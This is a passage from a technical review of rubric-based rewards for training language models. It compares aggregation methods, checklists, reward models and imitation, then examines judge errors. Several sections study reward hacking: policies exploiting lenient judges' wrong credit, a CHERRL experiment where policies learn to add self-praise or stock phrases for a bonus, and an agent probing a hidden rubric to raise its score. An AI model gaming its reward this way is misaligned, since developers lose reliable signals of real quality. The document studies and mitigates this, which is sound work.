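These methods measure how well each criterion distinguishes the rollouts, whereas the person who wrote the weights judged how much each criterion matters. Rollouts may differ a lot in whether they explain how to take a temperature and very little in whether they say when to seek care. The first criterion then gives the optimiser more information about these particular answers, but that doesn't make it more important to the parent. A judge's random errors also create variation, so a method based only on variation can treat them as useful differences.

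### Treating a rubric as an exam

Yazdani and colleagues go further and replace the weighted sum. They borrow item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, each rollout has an unknown quality *z*, and each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

P(rollout meets criterion) = Φ(*a* × (*z* − *b*))

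Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A rollout whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Higher discrimination makes that chance change more sharply with quality. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and criterion, and learns from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts, given a prior that most rollouts are near average.

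In the paper's illustration, two answers each meet four of five equally weighted criteria, so both score 0.80 under the weighted sum. One fails the hardest criterion and the other fails the easiest. A Chinese news report, Sina's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), gives their new rewards as +1.00 and +1.61 respectively. The second answer gets the higher reward because meeting the hardest criterion counts as stronger evidence of quality, so training can distinguish the two.

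This is reasonable in an exam that measures one ability, and the method assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality. It is riskier when the easiest criterion is also the vital one. For example, most answers about a feverish baby might say when to seek care, which would make that criterion easy. An answer that left out this advice but met harder criteria could then beat one that gave it but missed the harder ones. The rubric's points can't prevent this because they are no longer used to calculate the reward.

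The method still did well when Yazdani and colleagues measured the points that answers earned under the original rubrics. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts:

| Reward | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% |
| Weighted sum | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Item response theory | 75.5% |

Each result comes from one training run, so gaps of a point or less may not mean much. The advantage also did not appear with two other policies. On the share of criteria met, item response theory scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it with Llama-3.1-8B.

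Its more practical benefit may be less judging, because the model can estimate which criteria would reveal most about the current rollouts and the judge can skip the rest. With half the criteria, the policy earned 73.9% of the points, about the same as with the weighted sum of all of them. On the medical and science prompts, this cut requests to the judge by 49% and shortened each training step by 24–29%.

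## Choosing between rubrics, reward models and plain judges

Even with a good aggregation rule, a rubric takes a lot of work. A developer could skip the criteria and either download a reward model or ask a judge for a single grade. An experiment can show how much the extra work helps only if it changes the reward and keeps the policy, prompts and training method the same.

### Checklists against reward models

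*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each of 130,000 prompts, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways an answer could fail. Each item became a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. Every checklist also included a fixed item about answering directly and in a suitable tone, because policies in early trials had sometimes written an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

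The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then generated two answers to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both answers 25 times on every item, and programs checked what they could. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

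Two runs replaced the checklist with a learned reward model to choose the better answer, one using Skywork (27 billion parameters) and the other ArmoRM (8 billion). In a third run, the same 72-billion-parameter judge gave 25 overall grades, with nearly the same instructions but no checklist. A fourth run simply trained the model to imitate the judge model's own answers.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
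|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Imitation | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure how well answers meet stated requirements, and the last two measure general helpfulness. The IFEval figures use strict scoring, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for length. The checklist was the only reward that did not lower any of these scores. But Skywork scored higher than the checklist on both tests of general helpfulness, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, so the claim in the paper's title holds mainly for prompts with explicit requirements.

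The comparison with the plain judge best isolates the checklist's effect, because the same model graded with and without it. The checklist led by 8.0 points on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. When a prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

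Skywork's scores differed even between answers that met every requirement. It gave two good sentences containing the word "dense" 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork may have been responding to real differences in style, which would help on AlpacaEval, or the gap may just be noise. On FollowBench's content constraints, such as a request to also consider inflation when discussing interest rates, training with Skywork lowered the score from 60.0 to 52.8, while training with the checklist raised it to 66.4.

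The checklist's lead over imitation also depended on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had no post-training, checklists raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but imitating chatbot conversations raised it to 55.8. And because DPO used a fixed set of answers, the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that have to score new answers throughout training.

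### The same comparison with fresh rollouts

Weng and colleagues did test that, using the same prompts, settings and number of steps in their training runs with rubric, global and code scores. They also added a run with a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which they used as downloaded.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
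| Skywork | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, global score and checkers | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The full hybrid finished 5.7 points ahead of Skywork on average, but almost none of that lead came from writing. On WritingBench, Skywork gained 8.3 points and the hybrid gained 8.9. On IFEval, Skywork lost 1.0 point and the hybrid gained 12.1, and this 13.1-point gap accounts for about three-quarters of the lead. IFBench, which also tests whether models follow exact instructions, accounts for most of the rest.

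This pattern makes sense given the training prompts. About 5,000 of the 13,000 came from a dataset of explicit instructions, with an average of 1.8 code-checkable constraints per prompt. The hybrid reward tested those constraints directly, while Skywork's weighting of them depended on preferences learned from other data. A developer could add the same checkers to a learned reward model, but the experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how much of Skywork's deficit they would remove.

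Skywork was also at a disadvantage because it was built on a Llama model and the policy on a Qwen model, a kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found can hurt training. In addition, GPT-5 had written a rubric for each training prompt, but nobody had adapted Skywork to these prompts. The result is therefore a good guide for choosing between this hybrid and a downloaded reward model, but a weaker guide to how well a learned reward model can do at best.

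A plain judge would have been a poor substitute for Skywork on writing, where the global score alone reached only 53.2, but it did much better than Skywork on IFEval.

### Ranking tests don't settle the choice

The hybrid reward and the newer Skywork model rank answers almost equally well. Weng and colleagues report that the hybrid scores 85.1 on RewardBench 2 and Skywork scores 84.1. On RM-Bench, Skywork leads 92.8 to 91.1.

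The RewardBench 2 averages hide large differences in both directions. Skywork scored 98.4 to the hybrid's 82.7 on staying on topic, and it also led on factual accuracy and safety. The hybrid led by 97.3 to 81.2 on questions with several right answers and by 88.1 to 77.6 on mathematics. Skywork's lead on staying on topic may be partly superficial, since length and formatting help identify the good answers in that part of the test.

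Viswanathan and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch between how well a reward ranks responses and how well it trains a policy. On the original RewardBench, the older Skywork model scored 89.9 on difficult chat comparisons and 93.0 on safety, while the checklist scored 80.7 and 71.4. Yet the checklist trained the better policy on all three tests of stated requirements.

### A reward model trained for the task

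Downloaded reward models may do badly simply because they were trained on different data. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward model for medical questions. Either the policy (Qwen3-8B-Base) or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics for the runs that used rubrics instead of the reward model.

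In some of those runs, GPT-4.1 also refined the rubrics. It took the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by 16 strong models and revised the criteria to separate them. For one patient with a dangerous blood clot near the brain, two answers had tied at 18 out of 20. The revised criteria included urgent imaging, and the two answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

All the runs used GRPO. The first column below shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, the fully post-trained version of the same base model.

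| Reward | Wins | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| First-draft rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined rubrics | 34.4% | 35.1 |

Without refinement, the rubrics were no better than a reward model trained on the policy's own answers. Refinement put them ahead on both measures. However, the refined rubrics drew on answers from 16 strong models, while the reward models were trained on answers from one or two. Zhang and colleagues also note that successful reward models have been trained on up to 20 million pairs. Their result suggests that rubrics make better use of a few thousand prompts, which matters most in specialised fields where comparisons are scarce.

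### Imitating good answers instead

If a stronger model's answers are available, a developer can also train the policy to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning, which needs no judge during training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt and compared the result with the rubric-trained policies. The table shows how often each beat Qwen3-8B.

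| Training | Selected general prompts | Chatbot Arena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitation | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| First-draft rubrics | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined rubrics | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning with first-draft rubrics on the selected general prompts and in health, tied with it on the Arena prompts, and clearly lost to it in finance. Reinforcement learning with refined rubrics beat imitation in all four cases. A developer with unrefined rubrics could therefore spend a lot on judging and get a worse policy than simple imitation would produce.

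*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the two methods on seven benchmarks and also found nearly equal averages. With a 4-billion-parameter model, imitation averaged 45.0 and reinforcement learning with a weighted sum averaged 45.6. With 8 billion parameters, the averages were 49.9 and 50.4. But the methods had different weaknesses. The larger model scored higher with imitation on Arena-Hard (30.6 to 24.8) and HealthBench (40.4 to 36.4). On graduate-level science questions, imitation lowered its score from 42.9 to 31.0, while reinforcement learning raised it to 49.8.

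The difference was greatest on the physicians' criteria that training had not used. Imitation raised the smaller model's score from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas the weighted sum had more than halved it. Imitation also used rubrics, since each answer in its training data had the highest rubric score of six candidates. But using a rubric once to choose answers gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit it than using it as a reward for hundreds of steps.

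Imitation can also make a model worse. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, copying the 72-billion-parameter model cut the policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6. That policy had already been post-trained, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from a base model with much more to learn from good examples. A reasonable plan is to imitate selected answers first and then use reinforcement learning, as RubricHub did for its strongest medical model.

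### What judge-graded tests can't show

Programs can score IFEval and the multiple-choice tests, but the other results mostly depend on model judges. Tests that grade by criteria, such as InFoBench, WritingBench and HealthBench, may favour rubric-trained policies. On AlpacaEval, where the judge picks the better answer overall, Skywork beat the checklist. The test format can't fully explain the rubrics' advantage, since Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics also won when GPT-4.1 simply chose between answers. But GPT-4.1 had also written those rubrics, so the policy may have learned to produce the kind of answer GPT-4.1 tends to choose.

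Changing the judge can reverse a result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two models to compare science answers from before and after rubric training, without showing them a rubric. Counting only clear and consistent choices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers from before training 1.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 90.3% of the time.

Small gains are especially uncertain. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a rubric for 50 steps, and its average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

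Human comparisons would help, but the existing ones address a narrower question. Weng and colleagues had three non-experts compare 150 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The majority preferred the hybrid-trained policy to the untrained one in 50.7% of cases, preferred the untrained one in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. This is good evidence that training helped, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the hybrid-trained policy to the one trained with Skywork. Those two policies scored almost the same on writing.

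### What each method costs

A learned reward model takes much less compute to run than a judge, especially a judge that marks each criterion separately. Using rubrics also adds the work of writing one for each prompt.

Grading took Viswanathan and colleagues 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-seconds for each prompt's two answers. Training the policy on the same GPUs took about three hours. Reducing the grades per item from 25 to 5 cut the grading time to 40 hours. Results were similar on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent on FollowBench.

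During reinforcement learning, a slow judge can delay every step. Weng and colleagues measured 313 seconds per step with rewards computed by a program and 563 seconds with their main judge. Grading some answers while the policy was still writing others reduced this to 449 seconds, and a faster judge, which was less accurate on RewardBench 2, reduced it to 337. But the judge ran on up to 16 extra GPUs, as many as the training used. If all 16 were reserved for one run, even the 337-second version would need about twice the GPU time of the program-based reward.

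Writing rubrics with an open model can take as much GPU time as training. Qwen3.5-397B took about six hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts. At that rate, 13,000 prompts would need about 670 GPU-hours, about as many as training the 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-5 wrote the 1,865 rubrics through its API in about ten minutes, without any local GPUs.

Small experiments are much cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for judging in a 50-step run with roughly 320 training prompts averaging 7.4 criteria each, or about 4 cents per prompt and a tenth of a cent per answer. At the same price per answer, Weng and colleagues' 800 steps, with 512 answers each, would cost nearly $400, and several times more with the 30-item rubrics common in RubricHub. The cost also depends on the judge. In a separate test of research tools, one judge cost a fifth to a sixth as much as another and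 ranked the three tools in the same order.

Comparing every pair of answers takes even more compute, because sixteen rollouts form 120 pairs, but it can improve results. *MatrixReward* averaged 63.0 across four open-ended benchmarks by comparing answers on each criterion, while DAPO, which scored each answer separately against a rubric, averaged 56.1. That gap is larger than the gap between Skywork and the hybrid from Weng and colleagues.

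### What laboratories say they use

Technical reports from AI laboratories describe a mixture of methods. Weng and colleagues cite the reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025), DeepSeek-V4 (2026) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) as signs that rubrics, generative reward models and program-based checks are useful in large-scale post-training. Weng and colleagues don't say how each laboratory divides the work between these methods.

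The models already discussed vary in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade used learned reward models in 2025, while Kimi K2 judged its own answers against set criteria. Zhang and colleagues add that Kimi K2 weighed those criteria against its own prior assumptions.

Laboratories have added rubrics to their training without clearly replacing learned reward models. This is weak evidence about which method is best, since a laboratory may keep a reward model only because it already has one and running it takes little compute.

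### Matching methods to situations

The experiments support different starting points depending on the prompts, the available data and the budget.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main reason or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts contain exact limits or formats | Checkers, with a judge or reward model for the rest | Checkers added 3.5 points on IFEval to Weng and colleagues' rubric and global score |
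| Prompts contain several requirements that need judgment | A rubric for each prompt, plus a global score | Rubrics did better than plain judges and downloaded reward models on stated requirements |
| General chat or writing, with a tight judging budget | A learned reward model suited to the policy and prompts | Skywork nearly matched the hybrid on WritingBench, but did badly on exact instructions |
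| A specialised field with few human comparisons | Rubrics refined by comparing strong answers | First drafts did no better than a small reward model in health |
| A base model and good answers from a stronger model | Imitation of answers selected by rubric | It needs no judge during training, but can damage reasoning |
| A quick first experiment with no criteria | A plain judge | It improved exact instructions in one experiment and worsened them in another |
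| Answers are close in quality and judging is affordable | Pairwise comparison on each criterion | The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rollouts |

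## When the judge credits criteria the answer does not meet

A rubric can list the right criteria and still produce a bad reward if the judge misapplies them. When a developer grades a fixed set of answers, the judge's mistakes only make the scores less accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that during training, a systematic mistake becomes an incentive, because the optimiser reinforces the answers that trigger it.

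Wrong credit probably does more harm than wrong rejection. If the judge overlooks advice that an answer contains, the policy can often earn the reward by stating the advice more plainly. But when the judge credits missing advice, the reward doesn't encourage the policy to add it. Wrong credit is also the more common mistake among rubric judges, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic rewards. The review also cites a test of 18 judges on disputed criteria. On the harder half, their accuracy (averaged over met and unmet criteria) ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

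### One rubric, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues isolated the effect of crediting unmet criteria by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, all with rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers from successive checkpoints with the same rubrics and grading instructions. Any gap between the training score and the panel's score therefore came from differences between the training judge's verdicts and the panel's.

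Before training, the researchers compared both judges' verdicts on the starting policy's answers with the panel's majority verdicts. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Subject | Wrong credit | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |

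GPT-4o-mini got five in six verdicts right in medicine, and the medical policy trained with it did learn to meet more criteria at first. The panel's score for that policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250. It then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score for the policy kept rising.

Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

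### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the policy's apparent progress was false by grading answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected.

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria in answers about the feverish baby:

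| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel models that reject it | Counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek medical care | 5 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Asks the baby's age | 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | 2 of 3 | No |

The new credit has a total weight of 10, of which the panel unanimously rejects 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. Requiring unanimity makes this a conservative measure, since a majority rule would give a rate of 50%.

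| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share also rose by about 25 points, from near 39%, for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

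The trend in the rate is easier to interpret than its level. A criterion counts as new whenever the judge credits it after rejecting it at the previous checkpoint, so random changes in the judge's verdicts add to the rate even if the policy exploits nothing. These changes may account for some of the steady 15–28% under GPT-OSS-120B. The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, so that undeserved credits make up a larger share of the new ones. Either way, further training was producing little that the panel would accept.

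The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored 79.4–81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80 and GPT-4o-mini 74.5–76.3. The panel wasn't clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B at matching expert verdicts, so some of their disagreements may be the panel's mistakes. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it produced about seven times as many wrong credits in training, despite scoring only about five points lower on this comparison. However, the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and answers from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps may be harder to grade.

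### What the judges get wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples below use the feverish baby to illustrate these groups.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names a warning sign and explains why it is urgent" | "Watch for unusual sleepiness." |
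| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Asks the baby's age" | "The right advice depends on how old a baby is." |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | "Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care" | "Fever in young babies can sometimes be serious." |

These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects. Training produced more mistakes of each kind but no new kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect general limits of grading by rubric rather than weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, although similar proportions don't prove that the two judges fail on the same answers.

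Splitting compound criteria should help with the first group but not with the other two, which make up almost two-thirds of the cases. Stricter instructions may not be enough either, since the grading prompt already required judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied the extreme case, which they call vacuous credit, where the required content is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't ask for the patient's location or give a schedule, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

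Fan and Yoon tested how much the judges' verdicts depended on the content of an answer. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and kept the generic statements. The other deleted the generic statements and kept the required content. The judges then graded both versions.

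| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

After GPT-5.5 deleted the content that a criterion asks for, the answer lost its credit less than a fifth of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and less than a third of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. The exact figures depend on whether GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant. Some of the original answers may also have had no such content to delete, but crediting those answers is the same mistake.

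One wrongly credited criterion can change which answers training reinforces. Suppose four answers about the baby score 6, 7, 7 and 9 out of 15, for an average of 7.25. The judge gave the last answer 3 of its points for "asks the baby's age", but the answer only mentions that age matters. GRPO makes that answer more likely and the two 7-point answers less likely. Without the mistake, the last answer would score 6 and the average would be 6.5, so GRPO would make that answer less likely and the 7-point answers more likely.

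### How soon a policy finds a bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began to do so. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against its rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for one irrelevant feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if the answer has it. The first judge's score, which excludes this bonus, shows whether the answers are improving.

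Wang and colleagues used four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either medical prompts from HealthBench or instructions from the VerInstruct dataset, which made eight combinations of feature and dataset. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers had the feature. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

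The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a worse one. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and 0.5 means its odds were half as high in good answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench for the medical runs and on IFBench for the others.

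| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

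In both sets of prompts, the policy exploited a feature sooner if it often accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, so it becomes common before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so learning to write better answers initially discouraged it.

Six runs are too few to establish this, and some of the follow-up results don't fit. When the researchers raised the bonus to 1.0, the three-part format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than "feel free" on HealthBench (0.95 compared with 0.87), but hacking began later with the format (step 262) than with the phrase (step 70). The format may have been harder to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

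The damage was no smaller when it began late. Without an added bias, medical training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, training lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. A developer who tried out that judge for 200 or 300 steps would have seen no sign of the problem.

The policy never exploited two of the biases, the warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in answers to those prompts. The policy can only learn that a feature raises the reward if some of its rollouts include it, so longer training might still have led to hacking. The bonus was half the size of the whole rubric score, and most natural biases are probably smaller. With a smaller bonus of 0.3, the "feel free" exploit began at step 133 instead of step 91.

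A policy in reinforcement learning comes across these features by chance, but a capable model can also look for them deliberately. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a judge that scored poems against a hidden rubric. The agent wrote instructions for a small model to write poems, and the judge returned only scores. They compared the results with those of a prompt that gave no guidance and one that included the rubric.

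The hardest of the five rubrics rewarded features of Milton's style. In one run with a budget of 1,000 scores, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap between the two prompts. It first tried broad styles, then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them to its instructions a few at a time and tested which ones mattered. The average score rose from 3.3 for its first attempt to 6.2 on new topics. At the largest budget, however, Fable 5 stopped improving and finished at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

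Hiding a rubric from a policy therefore offers little protection. Training also gives a policy far more feedback than Fable 5 had, since Weng and colleagues scored about 410,000 answers in each 800-step run. But Girit and colleagues measured success only by the judge's score, so we can't tell from their result whether the agent learned what the rubric was meant to reward or what the judge mistakenly accepts.

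### Does training need the most accurate judge?

The choice of judge can affect a policy's score as much as training does. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges and the same medical rubrics. The policies scored between 29.6 and 33.9 on HealthBench, compared with 25.7 before training. The 4.3-point gap between the highest and lowest policy scores was slightly larger than the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst judge.

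In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on separate criteria wasn't enough to make a good judge. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, 97% of the model's answers ran to at least 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. In a test that cut answers off at about that length, the trained model scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. The judges gave one grade for the whole rubric, which may have left more room for a preference for length than separate verdicts do.

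In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against simply paying for the most accurate judge. They selected 12 judges from 52 candidates, used them to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial prompts, and had three frontier models grade the results. They also compared each judge's verdicts with those of the frontier models using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

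On the hard medical prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had about the same F1 as judges, 0.76. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma achieved one of the best results, but training with Qwen3-8B lowered the policy's score below its starting level. On the full range of medical prompts, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 37, compared with 46 for Grok's and 45 for Gemma's. Across all subjects, policies trained with Gemma averaged only one point less than those trained with the best judge in each case. Grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

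Agreement is a poor guide partly because it counts every mistake, including those that cancel out in GRPO because the judge makes them on every rollout in a group. Researchers also usually measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, and the policy may later produce answers that trigger mistakes this set did not.

These results don't contradict Mahmoud and colleagues. Several recent open models are cheap and fairly accurate, and Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak judges can do harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge (F1 of 0.54), an 8-billion-parameter policy still improved on hard medical prompts, but a 1.7-billion-parameter one fell well below its starting score. A reasonable approach is to use agreement to rule out poor judges, then choose among the rest by running short training trials and grading the resulting policies with other models. CHERRL's late onsets are a reason to keep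 grading after the trial ends.

### Making wrong credit harder to earn

Using two judges can help, but averaging their rewards is not enough. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' experiment, policies trained with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or only DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge scored 29.6 and 33.8 on HealthBench, respectively, and a policy trained on the average of the two rewards scored 30.7. The score rose to 34.7 when the researchers gave the group's average reward to the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the judges disagreed most, so that these rollouts had no effect on training.

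With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, they also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident in its grade, and the policy reached 36.4. The best result on science questions was only 0.6 points above the best result from a single judge. Comparing two judges can't reveal a mistake they both make, which limits the method if most models give the three kinds of wrong credit.

When a criterion has a definite answer, a developer can have a program make the final verdict instead of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has a language model extract a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the answer. For the tenant's email, the model would extract the date of the first report, and the program could accept "November 3rd" as well as "3 November"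 but reject an email with no date. In tasks with pictures, the system also hides the picture from the judge, which could otherwise work out the right answer and credit a response that never gave it. In the paper's audits, these steps reduced wrong credit for failed responses without making scoring less accurate overall.

Many criteria have no such value to extract. For these, Fan and Yoon's system, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer fulfils the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three. In the stent example, the judge might still give the answer 1 for fulfilling the requirement, but it should give 0 for containing the required action because the question about location is missing, so the credit is 0. An answer that gives the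 wrong sample size for a study contains the requested information but fails on the other two.

MetaRubric also rewords unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails. As a further check, a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. If that answer leaves out the relevant facts, the small model is likely to get the questions wrong.

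The full MetaRubric system improved on ordinary GRPO in every comparison. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 51.6% to 72.0% with a small Gemma model. But the best of three other GRPO variants achieved most of that gain without MetaRubric, reaching 76.6% with Qwen3-4B and 70.8% with Gemma. One of the three also slightly beat MetaRubric on the hard part of HealthBench with Qwen3-4B (13.3 to 13.0).

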